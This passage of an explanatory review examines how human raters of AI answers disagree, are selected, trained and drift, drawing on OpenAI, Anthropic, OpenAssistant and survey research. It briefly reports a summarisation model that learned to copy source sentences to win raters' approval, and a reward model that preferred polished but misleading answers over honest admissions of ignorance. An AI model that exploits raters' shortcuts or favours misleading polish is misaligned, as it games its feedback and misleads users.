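| Safety | May the model describe physical punishment for pets? | 16% | 0% | Decree |
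| Complying or refusing | Should it help design a game about overthrowing the government? | 5% | 4% | Decree |
| Two kinds of refusal | Should it correct a prejudiced question or explain the issue gently? | 20% | 0% | Decree |

The seven causes that need a decree make up about 83% of the causes recorded for MultiPref and 77% of those for HelpSteer2. The boundary between these causes and the others isn't sharp. The rule for complexity works only if the prompt gives some clue about the user, and a rule about errors won't help a rater who can't recognise them. Safety is also partly a factual question, since raters may misjudge how dangerous some information is.

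A decree can be reasonable. A company whose customers read answers on a phone may want short ones, and a rule to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers would probably raise agreement. In Coyne's terms, the raters would then be extending the designers' judgement, so their agreement would not show that users like short answers. For an unclear prompt, letting raters record a tie may be better than making them all adopt one guess about what the user meant.

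The percentages are uncertain. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to the same pairs, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58. Some disagreements caused by carelessness may also be mistaken for differences in taste. If a distracted rater picks at random between a long answer and a short one, anyone who reads the pair later may well attribute the disagreement to preferences about length.

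Ranking the criteria by priority would not remove all of this disagreement either. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted the overall choices of MultiPref's raters from the scores raters gave on each criterion. They made a prediction only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so that no trade-off was needed. Predictions from a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the other raters' average scores instead, the figure rose to 28.8%.

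Raters therefore disagree about which answer is better on a single criterion, before they weigh the criteria against each other. The 0.6% may be too low, since people may adjust their separate scores to fit a choice they have already made. But if raters' scores on each criterion differ this much, they will reach different verdicts even with a perfectly clear order of priority.

### Reward models on divided pairs

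Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't give almost the same score to two answers that divide raters, although in principle they could represent the disagreement that way. They trained one model on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 points when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 points when most considered the pair a tie.

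One likely reason is that developers often keep only the majority choice, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous verdict. Training on every individual rating made the models less confident overall but did not help them recognise divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUC, here the probability that a model's scores are closer together for a randomly chosen divided pair than for one on which raters agreed. The AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number reached up to 0.65, and they predicted which answer raters preferred about as accurately.

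In MultiPref, an AI model that judged answers in place of people picked a winner about as often when raters were strongly divided (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Zhang and colleagues then examined the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. For 21 of these prompts, some answers complied with the request and others refused. The judge preferred compliance every time, in effect applying a single policy to a question on which people disagree.

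### Raters who contradict themselves

If disagreement reflects taste, each rater's taste should be fairly stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always is, and argue in *Position* that many ratings are not genuine preferences. Some raters have no opinion and give a number because the task requires one, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. Survey researchers have documented both habits since the 1960s.

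To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, for cases in which one person gave similar material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) had 1,500 people talk to chatbots and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 such cases among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms.

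One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two similar requests for dangerous ways to run a nuclear reactor as 100 and 0.

Many of the other cases have a simpler explanation. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have had good reason to prefer one answer. The researchers analysed in detail 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. They attributed 25 of these to raters having no real opinion, and 18 of the 25 were greetings, thanks or similar small talk. Such ratings may well be close to random, but a developer can leave small talk out of the training data.

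Identical answers may have received different scores because of how they were presented. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated up to four answers from different models together, so a plain greeting might have scored higher beside poor answers than beside good ones. In later turns, they rated two answers from the same model. If that model wrote the same text twice, the rater may have moved the two sliders apart just to choose one. This could explain why one person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned investment advice. If so, the gap reflects the interface rather than a change in the person's opinion.

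The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of requests, and the two requests in each pair were not identical. One researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent and the other four to differ in harmfulness. In about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, raters scored the two requests differently in the direction that researcher considered correct, according to the classification in the paper's appendix. For example, raters gave a request for pupils' personal details a higher harm score than a narrower request about how a school records grades.

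The three equivalent pairs are better evidence, since 16.7% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. But their equivalence is debatable too. The average scores for the two reactor requests differed by 14.9 points. The wording alone could have caused this, or raters may have thought one request sounded more like sabotage. In another pair, both requests were for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one ruled out exploiting them. In a pair about self-injury, the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference.

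### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The effects seem smaller in the appendix, where Ghafouri and colleagues simulated majority votes among five raters. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from.

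The 13-point difference is between the two halves, so removing the more inconsistent half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers split the raters at random, so not every change is due to inconsistency.

The measure behind this split compares the spread of a person's ratings across different requests on one theme, such as harm to children, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't test whether people contradict themselves, because Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who gives a mild request 20 and a severe one 95 can count as more inconsistent than one who gives both 95. This may partly explain why the raters classed as consistent also gave higher harm ratings.

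The paper makes a good case that individual ratings are noisy, but a weaker one that there are often no preferences behind them. Kirk and colleagues expected the slider to add some noise. One PRISM participant gave 87 points, and later 54, to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That person may still have preferred it to the alternatives both times, and a pairwise rating would record only that preference. To find out, a developer would have to show the same people the same pair again after a delay, which is also a useful way to check raters.

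## Selecting paid raters and volunteers

Choosing good raters before they start is usually cheaper than removing careless or contradictory ones later. Selection can greatly increase agreement between raters, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more accurate. A test that rewards agreement can also exclude careful people who hold a different view.

### Five ways to choose raters

The most direct way to select raters is to have applicants judge items that the researchers have already labelled, and keep the people whose answers match. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets on the quality of arguments, lists consistency with experts among the main reasons for selecting annotators. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta required applicants to agree with its criteria on 80% of the answers in a 42-question test. In another test, with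 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether the people who supplied Meta's preference ratings took these tests.

Luck has a large effect on who passes tests this short. If all 31 questions are equally difficult, an applicant who would agree with the team 80% of the time in the long run has a 23% chance of passing, and one who would agree 90% of the time has a 19% chance of failing. A developer also needs many applicants. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) had people mark passages in machine-written texts. Of the 230 people who took the qualification task, only 50 were invited to the main one, and 45 accepted.

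A writing test is easier to score because the researchers don't need an answer key. Meta asked applicants to answer at least 6 of 18 prompts and passed those whose answers scored above 4 on average. Passing shows that an applicant has good language skills and is willing to make an effort, but a good writer may be a poor judge of facts.

Developers can screen raters by past work for free, because online marketplaces show how many tasks a worker has completed and what share the clients approved. But this is a weak filter. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Of the 200 who took part, 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers.

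Developers can also look at behaviour during screening. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) excluded workers who favoured the same option whatever the question. The five workers it lists chose their favourite option 65% to 72% of the time. The check is meant to test effort rather than opinion, but it would be unfair to a careful worker if that option was usually right.

Professional expertise matters most when the criterion is accuracy, as in the example of the two medicines. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking models, used panels from fields such as science, literature and law for criteria that need specialist knowledge. But experts don't always agree. The 36 writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.71, but when Zhang, Mille and colleagues asked three text-generation researchers how well summaries captured an article's main points, no pair exceeded 0.27. The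 tasks differed, and a ten-point scale probably lowered the second figure.

Volunteers select themselves. The developer can only decide where to advertise and whom to turn away.

### OpenAI's screening tests

Coyne observes that developers select and instruct their raters in very different ways, and often explain their reasons only partly or not at all. Two projects from 2022 illustrate these differences well because both explained their choices in unusual detail.

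For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Some of the prompts were sensitive, so the researchers wanted people who would notice harmful content and understand how different groups might see it. They used four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive text:** applicants marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
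- **Ranking answers:** applicants ranked several model answers by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
- **Writing:** applicants answered sensitive prompts that needed a careful response, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment:** applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

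OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for flagging and ranking and a score of 6 out of 7 for writing, and made the final choice subjectively. It included the self-assessment because it wanted a team whose members together covered many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired other raters from the same vendors without giving them a screening test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened raters 77.3%. The gap is larger than the stated margins of error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but it doesn't show that screening lowered agreement.

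OpenAI didn't randomly assign people to the two groups it compared, and the paper doesn't state that both groups judged the same answers under the same instructions. The instructions changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the unscreened raters mostly compared very good answers with very bad ones, they would have agreed more often even if they were less careful.

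The screening was also meant to select people who agreed with researchers and were sensitive to harm, not people who agreed with other raters. People who notice subtle problems may well disagree more about how serious those problems are.

The figures also don't show that screening worked. To find out, OpenAI would have had to hire some of the applicants who failed, give them the same items as those who passed, and compare both groups' answers with labels it trusted. Neither agreement rate measures correctness, so the unscreened raters may have shared more mistakes.

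OpenAI tested whether its reward models had learned the habits of particular raters. The researchers divided the raters into five groups, trained on the ratings of four groups and predicted those of the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been left out once. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.4% for raters whose ratings were used in training to 69.6% for those left out, which suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But the test covered only OpenAI's own raters, so it can't show how well the models would predict the ratings of people rejected in screening.

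### Anthropic's spot checks

Anthropic took a more relaxed approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk to talk to a model and choose between two answers at each turn. About 20 of them soon produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They vetted people from Upwork in a similar way, and the preferred group grew to about 30.

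The researchers did not filter raters by the quality of their labels. They checked raters' writing instead, which was easier, and assumed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diverse data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. If each position wins equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of 0.26. The researchers suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

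That reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if many of the raters' errors were random and averaged out in training. Systematic errors remain, such as the raters' frequent preference for answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers had not expected raters to check many facts. On a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, the model chose a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance.

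Bai and colleagues tried having raters review each other's conversations, but found that agreement was a poor guide to quality. Choosing between answers became harder as conversations became more sophisticated, so raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement could therefore have removed some of the best raters.

The researchers also considered judging people by how well they reviewed others, but these scores poorly matched the spot checks of people's own conversations. The scores may have been too noisy to be useful. Another possible explanation is that good writers are not especially good judges, which would undermine the assumption behind Anthropic's method. The paper does not test that assumption directly.

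| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where raters came from | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Main selection method | Tests before the work began | Spot checks of writing, mostly after it began |
| Criteria | Detailed instructions | Largely the raters' own interpretation |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between screened raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |
| Largest ethnic group in survey | Southeast Asian, 53% of 19 people | White, 68% of 28 preferred raters |

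The two agreement rates measure different things, and the raters judged different models and had different instructions, so the higher rate may not be due to OpenAI's screening.

### A pipeline that kept 4% of workers

The study by Zhang, Mille and colleagues shows more clearly how much selection can raise agreement. They wanted people to judge article summaries and started with the 200 workers described above, all with excellent records.

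The workers first read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as faithfulness to the article, and described the task in their own words. They then judged three summaries on each quality. Only 26 people (13%) passed the attention check and made at most one mistake, judged against the researchers' own ratings. These 26 could then take an endurance test, scoring 40 summaries over about an hour. Twelve finished it. Finding them cost $514 in total, or about $43 per person.

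The final task was to score how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight of the twelve workers, or 4% of the original 200, completed it within a week. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534. Among 276 workers who met the same entry requirements but had not gone through the pipeline, alpha was 0.080, hardly better than chance.

Selection probably accounts for much of this difference, but perhaps not all, because the selected workers had also received training and more than an hour of practice. Each of them judged all 30 sets of summaries, while the others completed two on average. The pipeline also failed to remove every careless worker. One who finished the endurance test had submitted most of the answers faster than a person could normally read the articles. Excluding that worker raised alpha for the test from 0.396 to 0.454.

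The researchers also checked correctness by comparing workers' scores with experts' on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval runs from –0.61 to 0.65, so the workers may have matched the experts fairly well or not at all. An interval that wide is typical of about ten data points rather than 50, so the researchers probably combined several questions into each point.

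Scores from the language model GPT-4 correlated with the experts' scores at 0.83, so the experts' scores were predictable to some extent. Raters recruited through a commercial service, CloudResearch, had an alpha of 0.513, nearly the same as the pipeline's workers, and their correlation with the experts (0.08) was similarly uncertain. Zhang, Mille and colleagues conclude that their method produces high agreement but does not guarantee correctness, and they suggest adding a separate check for correctness.

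### Volunteers at OpenAssistant

The German non-profit LAION organised OpenAssistant in 2022 and 2023 as a public effort to build an open alternative to the data behind ChatGPT. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and answers, labelled them and ranked competing answers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). The volunteers did not have to pass a test before taking part.

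In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's Discord channel, so it probably over-represents the most active contributors. English and Spanish dominate the data. The project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised it. A few enthusiasts also contributed a large share of the messages.

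The project asked volunteers to follow detailed guidelines rather than their own taste. When ranking answers, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore their personal beliefs and the answers' length. They were to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above an incorrect one. The project also asked them to research factual claims when labelling answers, and to skip any answer they couldn't verify.

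Volunteers reviewed each other's work, with three people checking each prompt and answer for spam, guideline breaches and quality. Writers earned points for contributions that others ranked highly and could lose points for spam. A "Trollboard" listed the users with the most reports and negative labels to help the few moderators decide whom to check. Moderators could delete messages, and the project banned people who pasted in text from ChatGPT.

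These reviews covered only the messages, so no second person approved a ranking before the project used it. Three people ranked the same answers, and a voting method combined their rankings, giving priority to the preferences with the most support. If two people rank three answers A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, the combined order is A, B, C. This limits the damage one careless person can do, but the combined order doesn't show where people disagreed.

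The paper gives no agreement rate for the rankings, and its training results are little evidence of their quality. Models trained on the volunteers' conversations generally did better on standard benchmarks than the models they started from. Further training on the rankings improved the models less consistently than OpenAI had reported. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their volunteers ranked answers written by people, while OpenAI's contractors ranked answers generated by the model being trained.

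Other volunteer projects require much less of raters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now known as LMArena, chat with two anonymous models and vote for one, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

### Volunteers compared with paid raters

Direct comparisons of paid raters and volunteers mostly come from tasks with a factual answer. For *Project RISE* (2020), volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers watched short videos and marked whether they showed industrial smoke. Most of the volunteers had attended a three-hour workshop with a researcher. The paid workers had to complete a tutorial, and the researchers kept only some of these workers. Both groups had to pass hidden test items in each batch.

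The two groups produced labels of similar quality. But since the researchers had trained one group and filtered the other, the result doesn't show that ordinary volunteers are as good as ordinary paid workers. The project attracted 60 volunteers in a year, and 12% of them (about seven people) did 86% of the work.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) similarly found that volunteers were often as reliable as paid workers, but took longer and were more likely to leave tasks unfinished.

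Volunteers seem likely to be about as careful as paid raters on preference ratings too, at least if they get similar training and checks. But they may prefer different answers. For example, people who volunteer to build a chatbot may like longer or more technical answers than most users do, and the smoke study can't detect such a difference. Paid raters aren't typical users either, but a developer who pays can recruit people who wouldn't volunteer.

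### How selecting for agreement narrows the range of views

Suppose 100 people apply to rate answers about religion. Seventy think a model should be blunt and 30 think it should be tactful, but all are equally careful. Each takes a test of 20 two-option questions. The two views lead to the same answer on 16 questions and to opposite answers on the other four. The researchers who wrote the answer key favour bluntness, and applicants must match the key on at least 16 questions (80%) to pass.

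If every applicant mistakenly answers 5% of the questions wrong, nearly all of the blunt applicants pass but only about half of the tactful ones do. The tactful share of the team falls from 30% to 18%, and a second test of the same kind would reduce it to 10%.

| | Before testing | After one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who favour tact | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Chance that two raters hold the same view | 58% | 70% | 82% |
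| Chance that tact wins a majority vote of three | 22% | 9% | 3% |

The agreement rate on the contested questions would rise substantially, even though no rater was more careful or accurate than before. Majority voting shrinks the minority's influence further, as the last row shows. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites research showing that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority raters.

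*AltRA-Test* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of AI judges. The simulation included a large and a small group of human raters with different views, and tested whether an AI judge agreed with the raters well enough to replace them. A judge that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even though it represented real people's views. A human applicant with a minority view faces the same problem.

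Some projects come close to this. *D2VBench* (2026), which concerns moral dilemmas in daily life, required annotators to have a master's degree, "no obvious value biases" and a kappa above 0.75 with the answer key on 50 samples. On questions of value, requiring agreement with an answer key may partly test whether applicants share the researchers' values. The review of argument-quality datasets found three that excluded people for disagreeing with other annotators. *RAVEL* averaged two experts' scores to preserve the diversity of their judgements, but then had the five experts who agreed most with the others recheck everything.

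Researchers often have an incentive to do this. Dataset creators interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) said that reviewers may treat low agreement as a sign of bad data, even when the aim is to record different opinions. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), many AI teams resist diverse groups of raters because they fear subjective judgements will make their models harder to reproduce.

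A pool of raters can also become narrow without a test. The volunteers in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), who labelled videos as normal or abnormal, were all Spanish and university-educated. The researchers acknowledge that this group may share a particular idea of what is normal.

If raters are supposed to apply the developer's policy, an applicant who can't or won't apply it is unsuitable, whatever their personal views. If raters are meant to represent users or the public, the developer should test how careful applicants are separately from what they believe. Attention checks and questions with clear factual answers can exclude careless people. The test can also include contested questions, but only to record applicants' views, so that the developer can check whether the final team still includes people who hold them.

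## Training raters and keeping them calibrated

Even a careful applicant has to learn what the developer means by a better answer. Training can bring raters much closer to the researchers' judgement, and practice with feedback seems to help more than explanation alone. Most of the controlled evidence comes from studies of people who rate job performance, pupils or exam candidates, because very few experiments have varied the training of people who rate AI answers.

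### A training sequence

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how an OpenAI team taught raters to compare summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. Only then did they write instructions for everyone else. A full sequence for new raters, based largely on that project, looks like this:

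1. Raters read the criteria. OpenAI's instructions listed six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, roughly in order of weight. They gave no firm rule for trading one off against another, and told raters that they would pick this up "through practice and feedback".
2. Raters study worked examples, each with the researchers' verdict and the reason for it. For the question about two medicines, an example could show a fluent answer losing because it misses a dangerous interaction.
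3. Raters judge practice items and get feedback. For some of its practice comparisons, OpenAI immediately showed raters which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. It paid them for this time.
4. Raters take a qualifying test, preferably on items they haven't seen. OpenAI kept those who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers. Chinese rules require developers to train and test their raters.
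5. Raters who have started work can ask questions. OpenAI ran a shared chat room and office hours, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call.
6. Raters train again when the rules change or their work gets worse. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining as a common response to poor ratings, along with filtering out the bad data.

When the criteria change, the developer also has to decide what to do with the older ratings. OpenAI trained each new reward model on all the ratings it had collected, although its procedures had become stricter over time. A team that records which version of the criteria applied to each rating can at least have people re-rate a sample of the old items and count how many verdicts change.

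Small projects often replace most of this with a single meeting. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three contractors independently scored the same five conversations with voice assistants on eight qualities. Before scoring the main set of 209, they discussed their disagreements with a moderator and agreed how to read the ambiguous parts of the scoring guide. The team left the guide unchanged and took only informal notes on these decisions, so anyone who joined later would have had to work much of this out again.

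High agreement straight after such a meeting can be misleading. OpenAI's researchers normally agreed on 65% to 80% of summary comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that increase probably came from one person pointing out something the other had missed, and some may have come from persuasion. A developer has to test raters on new items to find out whether they learned anything general from a meeting.

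### Two attempts to teach raters to judge summaries

OpenAI kept in close contact with its raters in 2020 because an earlier project had gone wrong. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues bought ratings from Scale AI, which they gave about 100 example comparisons and very short instructions. Under these instructions, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post.

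Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, then tested freelancers on items where several of these raters had agreed. The freelancers therefore had to match Scale's interpretation of the task, which could differ from the researchers'. However, Scale sometimes checked the work against a few labels from the researchers.

The model trained on these ratings learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. They also preferred the first three sentences of a post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

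Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Raters may also have checked mainly whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source, because this is a quick check. The ratings went into training almost as soon as they arrived, which made quality control harder, and the researchers did not catch the problem in time.

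For the 2020 project, OpenAI collected ratings in large batches and trained the raters as described above. It also asked them to read each summary without the post and write down what they thought it meant. This exposed ambiguities that a rater might overlook after reading the post.

Raters then agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of pairs of summaries from one model, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points). The raw percentages from the two projects aren't comparable, because raters chose the best of four summaries in 2019 and the better of two in 2020. The table therefore also gives each figure corrected for chance, as in kappa, assuming that each option was chosen equally often.

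| Who agreed | 2019: best of four | Corrected | 2020: better of two | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

Agreement between researchers is almost the same in both years after the correction, which suggests that the two tasks were about equally hard. Agreement between researchers and raters roughly tripled. The comparison is still rough because the 2020 figures for researchers leave out pairs on which someone had no preference, and the 72% agreement between two raters comes from the wider training data, where raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

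Raters also judged copying differently in 2020, when summaries made of copied sentences did poorly on Reddit posts. OpenAI had kept only posts whose human-written summaries were a certain length, so the copies may have been compared with better summaries, but such a large reversal probably also reflects a change in what raters were looking for. On news articles, the trained raters still preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written summaries. The researchers checked this by hand and generally agreed, so the 2019 raters may have been partly right about news.

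The improvement can't be attributed to training alone, because OpenAI also recruited through different companies, built its own rating website, and dismissed the raters who performed worst. It had no comparison group of untrained raters working on the same pairs.

OpenAI removed some of the remaining disagreement by combining ratings. On pairs that enough people had rated, single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. This is about the gain we would expect if raters and researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors. Under those assumptions, 72% agreement means that each person matches the underlying verdict 83% of the time. A majority of three would match it 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time.

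This suggests that much of the disagreement was random error, though the calculation can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers share. OpenAI usually collected only one rating per pair anyway, to cover as many pairs as possible.

Leaving out the raters who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence ratings were less useful than confident ones, but removing them made the model worse. Both results would make sense if the errors were mostly random, because a noisy rating still adds a little information. The qualifying test and the dismissals had also removed the weakest raters beforehand. If a group of raters all favoured copied text, their errors would not be random, and this reasoning would not apply to them.

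### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists have studied a similar method, frame-of-reference training, since the 1980s. It teaches raters a shared standard through scored examples. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a session of about 45 minutes. The trainer reads out the definition of each quality and the points on its scale, and describes behaviour that would earn different scores. Participants then watch and score a practice video, write their scores on a whiteboard and discuss them. Finally, the trainer explains which scores the person in the video should have received, and why.

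Gorman and colleagues combined four studies in which researchers randomly assigned a total of 471 students to this training or to a control session. The control session was the same length but consisted of the definitions and a general film about assessing performance. Both groups then watched two managers, one weak and one strong according to experienced assessors, and rated each on five qualities and overall.

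The difference between the two managers explained 54.6% of the variation in the trained students' ratings, compared with 33.5% in the control group. Trained students also disagreed less about how far apart the managers were. The improvement came from the trained students' lower marks for the weak manager on five of the six ratings. Both groups rated the strong manager about the same.

If this carries over to rating AI answers, training would help raters most with recognising bad ones. But the students saw only two managers. The control group also had no practice video, so practice alone may explain some of the difference.

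The wider literature also supports training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, though more on some measures than others. Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects whether raters rank people correctly on each quality, was among the most improved. This is encouraging for preference ratings, which depend entirely on order. However, these studies usually define accuracy as a match with expert scores, so training can't correct a mistake that the experts share.

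The parts of the training may have different effects. McCusker and Hauenstein, in *Rater training* (2017), tested them separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the standard made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group. A developer with only an hour for training should therefore probably spend most of it on practice items with feedback.

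Training doesn't always work, even for improving agreement between raters. In *Do you see what I see?* (2026), ten graduate students rated pupils' behaviour from video clips. Training reduced the differences between raters for disruptive behaviour but not for engagement with schoolwork, and overall accuracy did not improve. In *“On the same page”?*, researchers gave family doctors feedback on their marking of clinical assessments to even out how strictly they marked. The researchers found no evidence that the feedback worked, and the doctors' estimates of their own strictness became less accurate.

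Differences in strictness matter less when raters compare two answers. A rater who takes two points off everything will still choose the same answer as a more generous colleague. Ziegler and colleagues tried scores from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their project and found that even two good raters often used the scale differently. Raters can still disagree about which answer is better, and the failed attempts give little guidance on how to reduce that disagreement.

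New raters don't seem to need long experience to score reliably. Attali (2015), in *A comparison of newly trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, compared 14 beginners, who had passed an accuracy test after initial training, with 16 experts. The beginners' essay scores were about as reliable as the experts'. The test had removed weaker trainees, so the result supports training combined with selection. *JudgmentBench* cites similar evidence that novices can be about as reliable as experienced raters when they compare pieces of work instead of scoring them one by one.

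### Few experiments with AI raters

There seem to be no published randomised experiments from 2025 or 2026 on how different kinds of training affect people who rate AI answers. The closest is a before-and-after comparison in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026). Seven raters judged AI answers on 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then judged answers independently again. The researchers calculated how much each rater's match rate with labels from three experts changed between the two rounds.

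However, every rater attended the workshop, so a higher match rate in the second round could also come from practice or from remembering items the group had discussed.

A developer that already trains its own raters could run a stronger test fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign new raters either to read the criteria or to read them and also practise with feedback, then have both groups rate the same new items, for which it has trusted answers. To see whether training had merely taught raters to imitate the researchers, the developer would need some items whose answers don't depend on the researchers' opinion, such as otherwise good responses with planted factual errors.

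### Rater drift

Raters who pass the qualifying test may not keep applying the same standard. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites several studies showing that exam raters' standards change from one exam round to the next, a change researchers call rater drift.

Drift can also happen within one exam. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of practical exams for medical students, examiners marked filmed performances at different points in a sequence. They scored the same films 1.3 points (6.2%) lower late in the sequence than early on, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.35, or about a third of a standard deviation). A change in the students can't explain the difference. Earlier studies found that scores rose in some exams and fell in others, so a developer can't apply a standard correction.

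Other raters have stayed close to their training for years. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* followed practitioners who rated how well young people were coping in areas such as school and home. Their total scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.990 after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years. However, only 193 of the original 315 remained in the data by then, and they may have been the better raters. Correlation also can't show whether everyone had become stricter, because it stays the same if a rater lowers every score by the same amount.

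Tiredness and boredom may matter more in repetitive work. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), people each labelled 200 images in a session, with ten attention checks mixed in. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate. Another passed the attention checks, with eight out of ten, but declined in the second half before partly recovering, so attention checks can miss this kind of drift. The researchers picked these people because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

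A faster pace isn't a reliable warning sign either. The three raters in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and under 9 by the sixth batch. They also began giving the same label many times in a row. But they worked at almost the same pace on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they didn't, so the speedup may partly have come from practice.

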